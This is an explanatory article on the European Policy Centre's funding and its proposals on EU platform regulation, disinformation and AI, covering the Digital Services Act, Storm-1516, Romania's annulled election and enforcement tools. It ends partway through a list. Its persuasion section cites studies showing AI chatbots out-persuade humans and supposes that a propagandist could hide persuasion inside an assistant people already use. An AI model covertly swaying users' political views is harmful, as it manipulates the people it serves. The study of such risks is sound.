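# The European Policy Centre on platform regulation, disinformation and AI

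## The European Policy Centre and the EU laws it writes about

The European Policy Centre (EPC) is a think tank in Brussels that studies European Union policy and tries to influence it. Its analysts and advisers have written about online disinformation since at least 2019. They have also written about the power of the companies that run the largest platforms and build AI models. Most of their proposals are based on three EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs how online services handle illegal content and wider risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, sets competition rules in advance for the largest digital companies. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems and models according to their risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could carry out some EPC proposals using powers it already has under these laws, while others would need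 new legislation.

### The centre, its money and its authors

Three people set up the European Policy Centre (EPC) in 1996: Stanley Crossick, a lawyer and lobbyist; John Palmer, a former European editor of The Guardian; and Max Kohnstamm, a Dutch diplomat who had worked closely with Jean Monnet. The centre's *About us* page dates the start of its work to 1997 and its status as a non-profit under Belgian law to 2003. The centre describes itself as non-partisan and independent of governments, EU institutions and "all vested interests". Its stated mission is to promote European integration, so it is not neutral on that subject.

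The European Policy Centre reports an income of €5,822,087 for 2025 on its *Financing* page. The largest named grants came from two foundations, Stiftung Mercator in Germany (€436,135) and the King Baudouin Foundation in Belgium (€400,000). The Norwegian energy company Equinor donated €290,000, and an EU programme for citizens' rights and values paid an operating grant of the same size. Membership fees brought in €986,031. More than half of the total, €3,332,422, was for particular projects, events and publications.

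That last category includes the biggest payer, the Commission. The European Policy Centre's *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* lists €2,189,984 from the Commission for various research and external-policy projects. Together with the operating grant, EU money made up about 43% of the centre's income that year. Technology companies paid far less for projects. Apple and Intel gave €50,000 each, together under 2% of income. The Vodafone Institute, a telecoms company's think tank, gave €211,500.

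Technology companies are also members. The July 2025 membership list in the European Policy Centre's *Annual Report 2024* has Amazon, Apple and Google in the top "platinum" class and Facebook, TikTok and Huawei among the corporate members. Five of the seven companies that the Commission has designated under the DMA, all but Microsoft and Booking, belong to the EPC directly or through a subsidiary. The EPC has more than 350 members in all, including embassies, trade unions, charities and churches. The chief executive of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU sits on its governing board.

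The EPC takes money both from the companies that these laws regulate and from the institution that enforces them. EPC writers have nonetheless attacked both in public. Georg Riekeles told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in January 2025 that Elon Musk, the owner of X, was a "super-spreader" of conspiracy theories and lies. In August 2025, he and Varg Folkman wrote in The Guardian that the EU should bury the trade deal it had just reached with Washington. A few opinion pieces cannot settle whether funding affects which subjects get a project. In 2010, Katherine Smith and colleagues, working from internal documents of British American Tobacco, reported that the EPC had helped the company and other firms lobby for EU impact assessments that favoured business interests over public health. Hans Martens, then the EPC's chief executive, replied that the tobacco company was merely a member, "not very active",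 and got no special favours.

EPC papers carry a disclaimer. As worded in a paper by Andrew Duff, then a visiting fellow, financial support for the centre does not imply endorsement of the contents, which "reflect the views of the authors only", and supporters are not responsible for how anyone uses them. The wording mainly protects the funders, but it also means that a paper with the EPC's logo does not commit the centre, or the author's colleagues, to its argument. Colleagues at the centre do differ in emphasis on disinformation. According to the centre's annual report, Javier Carbonell, an analyst there, argued in 2024 that the new Commission had taken too defensive an approach to disinformation and should also look to democratic reform inside the EU.

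The work comes from three of the centre's programmes. Paul Butcher wrote on disinformation for European Politics and Institutions. He joined in 2017, according to the European Policy Centre's *Paul Butcher* page, and was no longer on the staff list by July 2025. Riekeles heads Europe's Political Economy, which covers digital and competition policy. According to the European Policy Centre's *Georg Riekeles* page, he worked on digital and single-market reforms in Commissioner Michel Barnier's private office from 2010 to 2014 and later advised Barnier in the Brexit negotiations. Folkman, an analyst in the same programme, is a former lawyer who covered competition and industrial policy for Politico Europe, according to the European Policy Centre's *Varg Folkman* page.

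Chris Kremidas-Courtney, a senior adviser in the Europe in the World programme, has a background in defence and treats disinformation largely as a security issue. They spent 34 years in US and NATO posts, according to the European Policy Centre's *Chris Kremidas-Courtney* page. Carl Dolan is the centre's senior adviser on ethics and transparency.

Two co-authors work for other organisations. Max von Thun, who wrote a commentary with Riekeles in November 2023, works for the Open Markets Institute, a Washington-based group that campaigns against monopolies. Pencho Kuzev works for the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, the political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats and itself an EPC member.

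### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers almost every online service that carries other people's content, from web hosts to marketplaces, and its duties increase with the size of the service. The strictest apply to very large online platforms, which average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months. When one reaches the threshold, the Commission designates it as very large, and the extra duties begin four months later under the Commission's supervision. The same rules apply to search engines of that size.

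The core of that regime is a yearly cycle. Under Article 34 a platform must identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. It must do so at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law sorts them into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child;
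- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects concerning gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Disinformation is not a separate group, so a campaign of false stories about a candidate would fall under the third and false claims about a vaccine under the fourth. In each case the platform has to examine how its own systems contribute, including content moderation, advertising and the recommender system (the algorithm that decides which posts a user sees and in what order). It also has to consider deliberate manipulation, for example through networks of fake accounts.

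Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The article lists options without prescribing any one of them. A platform might redesign a feature, adjust its recommender system, hire moderators for a neglected language, stop paying advertising money to certain accounts or label deepfakes. An outside auditor, whom the platform chooses and pays, checks compliance once a year. The platform sends the results to the Commission and publishes them, without confidential passages, within three months of receiving the audit report.

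The company writes the first account of the harm it may be doing. This is a sensible way to get information that only the company has, but it has an obvious weakness, because a platform that finds little risk has to do little to reduce it until someone contradicts its assessment. The auditor, the Commission and independent researchers can all do so. The Commission may demand documents, and the platform must give researchers access to data once a national regulator has vetted them.

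The DSA does not make falsehoods illegal. It defines "illegal content" as whatever already breaks another EU law or the law of a member state, such as incitement to hatred or, in some countries, certain false statements about an election. Users can report such content, and a platform that knows about it and leaves it up may become liable. If a popular account claims, wrongly but lawfully, that a minister is secretly ill, nobody can use the DSA to demand the post's removal merely because it is untrue. But the Commission can ask whether the platform's design pushes claims of this sort to millions of people, whether fake accounts are boosting them, and what the platform has done about it. A platform may still delete a lawful post under its own terms of service, but it must then give the user a statement of reasons and a way to appeal. Its mitigation measures must also respect freedom of expression,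 so deleting too much can also be a failing.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and up to 1% for supplying wrong or misleading information. If the company continues to defy it, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Emergency and suspension powers exist for extreme cases.

### How a voluntary code became a benchmark

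The duty to take "reasonable" measures against disinformation does not specify which measures are reasonable. Part of the answer now comes from the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which is older than the DSA. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in October 2018, along with advertising bodies. They promised, among other things, to cut off advertising revenue for those who spread disinformation, make political advertising transparent and act against fake accounts. The companies reported on their own progress, and nobody could penalise them for falling short. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it criticised the uneven application and the lack of common indicators for judging the results.

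A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and country-by-country reporting. It was still voluntary. Twitter, by then owned by Musk, withdrew in May 2023.

In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the text as a code of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA, with effect from 1 July 2025. Since then, the yearly audit of each very large platform that has signed has covered its commitments under the code, so an outsider checks what the company used to report about itself. The Commission can also now use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether such a platform has done enough about disinformation risks. Full adherence counts in a platform's favour but does not prove compliance.

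A platform can still refuse to sign, as X does, but it must then reduce the same risks by other means. According to the DSA's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account when it decides whether there has been a breach. The code is weaker in that signatories choose which commitments to accept. Google, one of the most important signatories, was promising less shortly before the conversion gave the code legal weight. In January 2025, it told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube's rankings.

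### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA deals with market power and does not address disinformation, but it is relevant here because several EPC authors attribute platforms' influence over public debate to their economic position.

Ordinary competition law works after the event: an authority defines a market, proves that a company dominates it, and then proves abuse, often over many years. Under the DMA a fixed list of duties applies from the start to every "gatekeeper", a company that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is one if it meets three tests:

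- It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

The service must also be on the law's list of "core platform services", which includes search engines, social networks, app stores, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and online advertising. AI models are not on the list, which is why several proposals would extend the law. A company can contest the presumption, and after a market investigation the Commission can designate a company that misses the thresholds.

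The duties cover conduct familiar from past antitrust cases. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals in search results, or combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent. It may not use the private data of businesses on its platform to compete with them. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and let users remove pre-installed apps and take their data to another service. The first six gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement, well above the DSA's ceiling.

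### The AI Act

Two parts of the AI Act bear on the EPC's subject. The first is the set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can support many different applications. Since 2 August 2025, companies releasing a new model of this kind have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. (Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.) For the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, developers must also test for and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The term here refers to risks from a model's capabilities, whereas in the DSA it refers to risks from how a platform works. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.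 Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The other place is Article 50, on synthetic content. A company that offers an image, audio, video or text generator must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art. Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the marking to generators already on sale by 2 August. The amendments also moved most rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not, however, bind people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who anonymously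 posts a fake video as a hobby does not have to label it under the AI Act, and a foreign influence operation is unlikely to label its own. In those cases the EU has to rely on the platform's duty under the DSA to reduce the risk.

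## How disinformation spreads, what AI adds, and what the EPC's authors would do

People deliberately spread falsehoods mainly to earn advertising money or to change public opinion. In *Disinformation and democracy*, Butcher (2019) asked why both motives had become so much easier to act on. He gave commercial and technical reasons, but he thought many Europeans' desire to read this material mattered more in the long run.

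### The trade in false stories

Online advertisers pay for page views, so an invented story can earn as much as a true one and costs less to produce. The writer can also stay anonymous. Social networks show users more of what they have already liked, and they put news in the same feed as holiday photos and jokes. Posts that provoke a reaction do best there, and outrage and fear are easier to provoke than happier feelings.

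Butcher's main example is the Macedonian town of Veles, where students and teenagers ran dozens of fake American news sites during the 2016 US election. One of their stories was that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Some of them made thousands of euros a day, in a country where the average income was €350 a month, and they didn't care who won. American conservative activists then noticed the sites and apparently began working with them. Butcher thought Europe had escaped an industry on this scale only because each of its languages has fewer readers.

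Butcher's explanation of why people turn to disinformation starts with distrust. The Russian state channel RT attracted viewers partly because it admitted its bias and told them the BBC was biased too. Stories about immigration, terrorism and corrupt politicians did well because populist parties had already made those subjects their own, and the stories pushed readers further from the mainstream. Russia mostly amplified existing divisions. "Russian meddling is not mind control", he wrote, and he criticised the EU for concentrating on it while neglecting disinformation made at home.

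He conceded that nobody could easily prove a decisive effect on any election. Citing BuzzFeed, he wrote that fabricated stories had a larger online audience than real news late in the 2016 campaign. Even this evidence on reach is weaker than it looks, because BuzzFeed compared only the 20 best-performing stories of each kind and counted Facebook shares, reactions and comments rather than readers.

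### Why Butcher trusted neither platforms nor governments

The case for letting platforms regulate themselves is that they can act faster than a court and that only they can see how a story spreads. By 2019 they had hired more moderators and were changing their algorithms, if only to protect their reputations. But Butcher found the results erratic. When Facebook experimented with moving publishers' posts to a separate feed in Slovakia, major news sites lost most of their interactions overnight. (He gives the drop as 400%, which is impossible; the Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik had reported that interactions fell to about a quarter of their usual number.) Facebook also dropped its warning labels on disputed stories after finding that they hardened people's beliefs, but did not share the research.

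Butcher's deeper objection was to the power involved. Facebook preferred to "demote" suspicious posts, showing them to fewer people, rather than delete them. Butcher considered this censorship too, one that users could neither see nor appeal against, whereas voters can at least challenge a government that censors. The DSA has since partly met this objection by requiring platforms to give reasons and allow appeals for demotion as well as deletion.

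State regulation worried him just as much. Germany threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove certain content within 24 hours, which gave them a reason to delete anything doubtful. (The law applied only to content that was already criminal, though Butcher treats it as covering fake news.) During election campaigns, France let candidates ask a judge to order the removal of false stories, but people also form political opinions between campaigns. In Hungary, the government controlled most of the large media, and an anti-disinformation law would have given it a good excuse to silence the rest.

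His best example is EU vs Disinfo, a debunking service run by the EU's diplomatic corps, which accused three Dutch outlets of spreading disinformation about Ukraine. The accusation rested on a mistranslation, and the service eventually retracted it. By then, one of the outlets had gone to court and the Dutch parliament had passed a motion calling for the service to close.

His recommendations followed from this double distrust:

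- The Code of Practice should remain voluntary, with public progress reports and the threat of regulation behind it.
- Platforms should open their data and algorithms to researchers, and the Commission should consider legislation if they refused.
- Advertisers should share a Europe-wide blacklist of suspicious sites, to cut off the money.
- Courts, and not companies or politicians, should decide what counts as disinformation.
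- EU vs Disinfo should either keep to Russian propaganda in the eastern neighbourhood or move to a more independent body.
- Media-literacy campaigns should reach older people as well as schoolchildren.

The EU did what Butcher asked on data access. It went further on the code, making it a benchmark under the DSA, although he had warned that compulsion would probably backfire. The voluntary model has worked poorly in practice. Butcher wanted consequences for any company that withdrew, but Twitter faced no direct penalty for leaving in 2023.

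Stefan Heumann, a German political scientist, shared Butcher's view that the EU was too preoccupied with Russia, but wanted firmer rules. According to the EPC's summary of his chapter in *Protecting democracy in the EU*, Heumann (2019) proposed a "Disinformation Index" to measure how well each member state could resist disinformation. He also wanted to hold parties and campaigns to account and set clear rules for platforms. Such an index could embarrass a government that neglected the problem, but it would not show how many people had believed a particular lie.

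### Storm-1516 and the part AI plays in it

Six years later, Chris Kremidas-Courtney's commentary for the European Policy Centre, *Storm-1516* (2025), described the problem very differently, as a "cognitive war" that Russia is waging against Europe. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's former name for a Russian influence operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had just published a long report on the operation through its parent body, the SGDSN. Kremidas-Courtney relied on that report, but several details in the commentary do not match it.

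| Claim in the commentary | What VIGINUM reported |
|---|---|
| 77 operations "against Europe" since August 2023 | 77 operations up to 5 March 2025, but not all against Europe: at least 12 targeted the US election |
| Burner accounts | Correct: throwaway accounts launched 45 of the 77 |
| Fake versions of Le Monde, Bild, The Guardian and Deutsche Welle | None of these. The fakes include sites posing as Kamala Harris's campaign and the German defence ministry |
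| Deepfakes of Hamas threatening the Paris Olympics | The video exists, but VIGINUM does not call it a deepfake |
| A fake site offering French voters a €100 "Macron bonus" | Correct: the site copied that of Macron's coalition and asked for social security numbers |
| Pick-up by prominent Western politicians | Correct: members of both houses of the US Congress, according to press investigations |

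The cloned newspapers may come from another Russian campaign, which imitated The Guardian and Der Spiegel, according to The Record. Cloning does not need AI. Butcher's paper reproduces an example from 2017, a page-for-page copy of the Belgian daily Le Soir with one false story about Emmanuel Macron's funding.

The Hamas video matters more because it is relevant to how much of the operation depends on AI. VIGINUM believes the operators recruited people, mostly amateur actors, for more than half of the 77 operations. Many read out a script, some in heavily accented French or English. Since at least February 2024, the operators have also used synthetic faces and voices. In one probable deepfake, they used the identity of a real former pupil of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, to accuse Walz of sexual assault.

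Distributing the video takes more work than making it. A throwaway account posts the clip as the testimony of a "whistleblower". A news site, often in Africa or the Middle East, then publishes an article about it, usually for money, so the story seems to come from a respectable source. The South African admitted receiving about €620 for one such article. Pro-Russian influencers, some of them also paid, share the article until politicians and ordinary users pick it up without knowing where it came from.

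AI has probably made the biggest difference to the websites that support disinformation campaigns. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, runs a network that VIGINUM links to at least 293 sites, many of them posing as local newspapers. Most of their content is real press articles reworded by generative AI. The network registered more than a hundred domain names for German audiences in the seven weeks after Germany's governing coalition collapsed. The small market in each language, which Butcher credits for Europe's relative safety, no longer offers much protection when AI can fill a German or French newspaper at almost no cost.

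Kremidas-Courtney wants better digital literacy, faster removal of AI-made fakes and joint detection by democracies. Joint detection is the easiest to defend, since VIGINUM traced the operation partly through work by American researchers, journalists and companies. Faster removal is harder to defend because the DSA does not let anyone demand the removal of a lawful falsehood, and a rule aimed at AI content would miss the videos with actors. Platforms could more usefully act against the fake accounts. VIGINUM found that platforms had suspended few of the dozens that journalists had already exposed, which weakens the case for self-regulation.

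### Reach, persuasion and votes

The commentary ends with the claim that disinformation is now "convincing enough to swing elections". To swing an election, it has to reach voters, change what they think, and change enough votes to alter the result.

Disinformation's reach is easier to show than its effect. The Walz video had more than five million views on X within 24 hours, but VIGINUM considers the operation's real effect hard to estimate. A view may come from a bot, a supporter who already agrees or someone in another country.

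Counts of AI material from the 2024 European campaigns are low. Sam Stockwell, writing for the Alan Turing Institute in London, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. He found no clear evidence that they affected the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year, including the European one. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and neither count can include undetected fakes. Much of the AI material in France was also domestic. The research group AI Forensics found 51 uses of AI-generated images in parties' campaigns there, none of them labelled.

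Since 2019, the evidence has changed most on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a group that chatted about something non-political, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

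Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the first experiment, the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to a human's speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply during a conversation, which is of little use to an operation that posts short videos.

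Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The effects extend beyond stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, and in the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

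A chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, as the psychologist David Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The article calls this "a high bar to clear". A propagandist might get round it by hiding the persuasion inside an assistant that people already use. The experiments that AIhub describes did not test that, because the researchers told every participant that they were talking to an AI. They show that a chatbot arguing openly can sway willing listeners, but they are poor evidence about covert influence, which is closer to what Kremidas-Courtney fears.

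There is even less evidence about disinformation's effect on votes. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the posts they could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users, most of them strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. That campaign predates generative AI, but it is closely related to Storm-1516, which VIGINUM has found coordinating with accounts from the same organisation.

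Romania is the strongest evidence for the opposing view. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one account that had paid $381,000 to users who promoted him. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, and the Commission opened DSA proceedings against TikTok eleven days later.

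Those documents discuss coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommender system far more than deepfakes. They show that someone artificially boosted reach, but not how many votes this won. It is also less clear than it first seemed who was responsible. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the suspect influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that no court should annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence.

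The rerun in May 2025 suggests that Georgescu's support did not come only from TikTok. The authorities had barred him, but another far-right candidate, George Simion, took 41% in the first round before losing the second to Nicușor Dan. This fits Butcher's theory of demand better than the idea that a foreign power had manipulated the public. A small effect could still decide a close race, so Kremidas-Courtney's claim is possible, but nobody has yet shown that this happened.

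### The European Democracy Shield and its critics

The Commission published its European Democracy Shield, a plan rather than a law, on 12 November 2025. A new European Centre for Democratic Resilience is to connect national and EU experts on manipulation, and member states can choose whether to take part. The Commission also promised a protocol for coordinating responses to major online incidents under the DSA, a network of independent fact-checkers covering all the EU's official languages, and better monitoring of online debate around elections. Other measures include guidance on AI in campaigns, support for independent media and a voluntary network of influencers to explain EU rules.

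In *Democracy shield*, a commentary published the same day, Carl Dolan (2025) argued that blaming foreign manipulation implies that people who support extreme parties have merely been misled, when many hold a coherent if unpalatable view of the world. Such condescension could itself increase polarisation. He also cited a review in Nature which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is rare and concentrated among a small minority who already hold extreme views. The review is good evidence against the idea that the public is generally deceived, though it cannot rule out a sudden surge like the one in Romania.

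Dolan also complained that the EU was weakening the groups that defend democracy. A proposed directive on foreign-funded lobbying could let governments brand critical organisations as "foreign agents". Media companies had warned that the vague wording of the EU's rules on political advertising would make them avoid issues such as the environment. The Commission planned to more than triple its funding for civil society, to €3.6 billion, but small groups found the money hard to obtain. Dolan thought the EU's real leverage was its power to withhold funds from governments that break the rule of law, and that it had wasted some of this leverage in 2023 by releasing €10.2 billion to Hungary, allegedly in exchange for Hungary's support on Ukraine.

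Dolan and Butcher, writing almost seven years apart, agree that disinformation is mostly a domestic problem. Kremidas-Courtney puts far more weight on Russia. The two positions are partly compatible, because people can support exposing a Russian network without believing that it explains the rise of the far right. But they lead to different priorities, because money and attention spent on foreign interference will do little for voters whose distrust of the government has other causes.

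The Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin and EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, criticised the Shield as too weak. It gives the Commission no new power over platforms, and a government that benefits from disinformation can stay out of the new centre. In the plan's defence, running elections is a national responsibility and the DSA already contains binding powers over platforms, but this defence depends on the Commission using those powers.

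MCC Brussels makes the opposite objection, that the Shield is a way to police dissent. It is an offshoot of a Hungarian college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed with large shareholdings. In its report *Manufacturing Misinformation*, Norman Lewis (2025) counted 349 EU-funded projects on hate speech and disinformation, worth almost €650 million, and argued that the Commission was paying for a campaign against free speech. The Commission replies that it is also protecting free expression, and the Shield does not create an offence of spreading falsehoods or a power to remove lawful posts. The worry about official fact-checking is harder to dismiss after the Dutch case, in which an EU service publicly accused newspapers because of a bad translation. Butcher proposed making such work independent of the EU institutions. The new fact-checking network is supposed to be independent, but much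 of its funding is likely to come from the Commission.

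## Enforcing the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act against large platforms

The DSA can protect elections only if the Commission enforces it, and in early 2025 several EPC writers feared that the Commission was becoming less willing to do so. Trump had just returned to the White House after promising not to let Europe "take advantage of our companies". The Financial Times reported that the Commission was reconsidering its DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google, but the Commission denied this. In *Doubling down, not backing down*, an EPC paper from that February, von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev argued that the EU should respond by enforcing its laws more vigorously.

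### Fines, market power and American pressure

The authors write that for 15 years the Commission had pursued one abuse at a time. It would fine the company and order a narrow change, and the company would pay and keep growing. Even fines in the billions had become "an acceptable cost of doing business".

They blame this partly on treating each harm separately, with different officials handling competition, privacy and harmful content. In their view, all these harms result from the size and market power of a few companies, so narrow remedies will keep failing.

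Market power explains some harms better than others. It makes it hard for users and advertisers to leave a platform they dislike. But the teenagers in Veles could have sold advertising on false stories in a more competitive market too, and several smaller networks might compete even harder for attention. X is also an awkward case, because it is one of the platforms that worry the authors most, yet the Commission decided in October 2024 that it was not an important enough gateway for businesses to be a gatekeeper under the DMA.

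Folkman and von Thun had opposed a bargain with Washington a month earlier, in *How the EU should stand up to Trump's Tech Bros oligarchy* (2025). They argued that Trump would take a concession as weakness and demand more. They also called the companies' dominance a matter of national security, and argued that European start-ups would never grow without rules to make room for them.

### Restricting a platform's service

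The first tool in the February paper is to restrict the services of a company that seriously harms the EU's security, democracy or fundamental values. The model is Brazil, where a Supreme Court judge suspended X in August 2024 after it refused to block certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied and was back within six weeks.

The DSA gives the Commission much less room to act. Suppose that two weeks before an election, a very large platform seems to be boosting one candidate's videos and hiding those of rivals. The Commission can demand documents, order the company to preserve data and open formal proceedings. It would examine whether the platform had assessed and reduced the risk to elections. Proving deliberate bias in two weeks would be very difficult.

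Article 70 is probably the most useful power at this stage. It lets the Commission order interim measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points, at first sight, to an infringement. The Commission could order the platform to undo a suspicious change to its ranking until after the vote. Threatening to use the power can also work. In April 2024 the Commission said it might do so against a TikTok Lite scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok suspended the scheme two days later.

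Article 36 covers crises, which the law defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. A manipulated election might not qualify. If it did, the board of national regulators would first have to recommend action. The Commission could then require the platform to reduce its contribution to the threat for up to three months, and could extend this once for the same length of time. But the platform would choose the measures, so this power is weakest against a company acting in bad faith.

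A fine would come long after the vote. The Commission took two years to reach its first decision against X.

The Commission cannot order the suspension of a service itself. Under Article 82, it can ask the Irish regulator to act under Article 51(3) only if it has exhausted its other powers and the infringement is still causing serious harm that no other EU or national power can prevent. The regulator must then ask a court, which can suspend the service only if the infringement involves "a criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety of persons".

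The example fails here because secretly boosting a candidate does not threaten anyone's life, though it may breach the DSA and perhaps national election law. The answer might change if the platform also left up calls to attack polling stations, but even then the court could suspend it for only four weeks at a time.

The paper quotes this condition to show that the DSA has strong safeguards against censorship. But the condition also rules out the paper's main concern, so the paper calls for an amendment to permit permanent bans for "election interference, espionage, or foreign propaganda". It defines none of these terms. Every large platform carries some foreign propaganda, so whether millions of people lost the service would depend on how the law distinguished hosting propaganda from taking part in it. A narrower amendment could let a court temporarily suspend a platform that had deliberately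 manipulated an election.

Regulators can also use data protection law to ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's authority used this power to block ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Neither company had an EU base at the time, so the Italian authority could act alone. For Meta, TikTok and X, the Irish authority takes the lead, and the others can step in only in urgent cases, for up to three months. The paper also proposes that regulators use the law's special protection for data about political opinions against feeds that manipulate voters.

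### Can the EU ban an algorithm?

In *Straighten up, Europe!* (2025), Riekeles wrote that the DSA had given the EU the power to "ban algorithms that amplify lies".

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, changing an algorithm is only one of the ways a platform may reduce its systemic risks. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the board of national regulators takes these risks to concern a platform's design and large-scale effects, not individual posts. The Commission would have to show that a ranking system created a serious risk, for example to elections, and that the company had not done enough about it, not just that the system had spread many false posts.

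In practice, though, the result could come close to what Riekeles describes. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system, in which a feed keeps showing someone more of the same. It objected to the feed's harmful effect on users, whether or not the videos are true. The Commission told TikTok to change the feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it will have forced a platform to give up a particular way of ranking videos.

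### Breaking up companies

The second tool is a structural remedy, an order that changes what a company owns. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells on it has a reason to favour itself. Making it sell one of the two businesses removes that reason, while a conduct order leaves it in place and needs constant supervision. The authors think the threat of a structural remedy could be enough to deter abuse.

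EU competition law already allows the Commission to break up a company, but under Regulation 1/2003 it can do so only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if any equally effective one would burden the company more than a breakup. The DMA's test is stricter. The Commission must normally have issued at least three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, and must then find in a market investigation that the company has kept or strengthened its position. The first such decisions came in April 2025, so a breakup under the DMA is probably years away. The paper proposes relaxing both tests, but the Commission concluded in its April 2026 review that the DMA needed no revision at this stage.

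Google's advertising business is the best test of the existing powers. Google runs the tools publishers use to sell advertising space, the tools advertisers use to buy it, and the exchange that connects the two. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange. The Commission said that only a sale of part of the business seemed likely to end the conflict of interest, but it let Google propose a remedy first. In November Google offered changes to its products instead of a sale.

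The paper predicted American support for this, because the US was also trying to break up Google and Meta. But in September 2025 an American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and in November another rejected the government's case for separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

If Washington tried to force the EU to drop its digital rules, European Policy Centre authors would have the EU use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows trade countermeasures. The law applies when another country uses, or threatens to use, measures affecting trade or investment to interfere with the choices of the EU or a member state. Trump's threats of tariffs over digital rules look much like what the law describes.

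The EU could respond with tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, or limits on investment, services and intellectual property rights. The paper suggests targeting companies close to Trump, for instance by taxing Tesla cars and Starlink equipment or excluding American cloud providers from public contracts. It adds that the power to limit services could in principle support a platform ban. Such a ban would avoid the DSA's criminal-offence test, but would cut off European users because of a dispute between governments.

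The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states must then decide by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27, with 65% of the EU's population) that coercion is taking place, and vote again on countermeasures. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, proposes letting the Commission make the initial finding of coercion, because hesitant governments can block the process before anyone has discussed a response.

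The EU had not used the instrument by that month. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the law is good enough and the obstacle is political. A deterrent may work without being used, but only if other governments believe the EU might use it.

### Six supporting actions

The paper also has six proposals for making enforcement stronger:

- The Commission should treat harms to competition, privacy and public debate as results of the same market power, and treat the companies as political actors that threaten European sovereignty.
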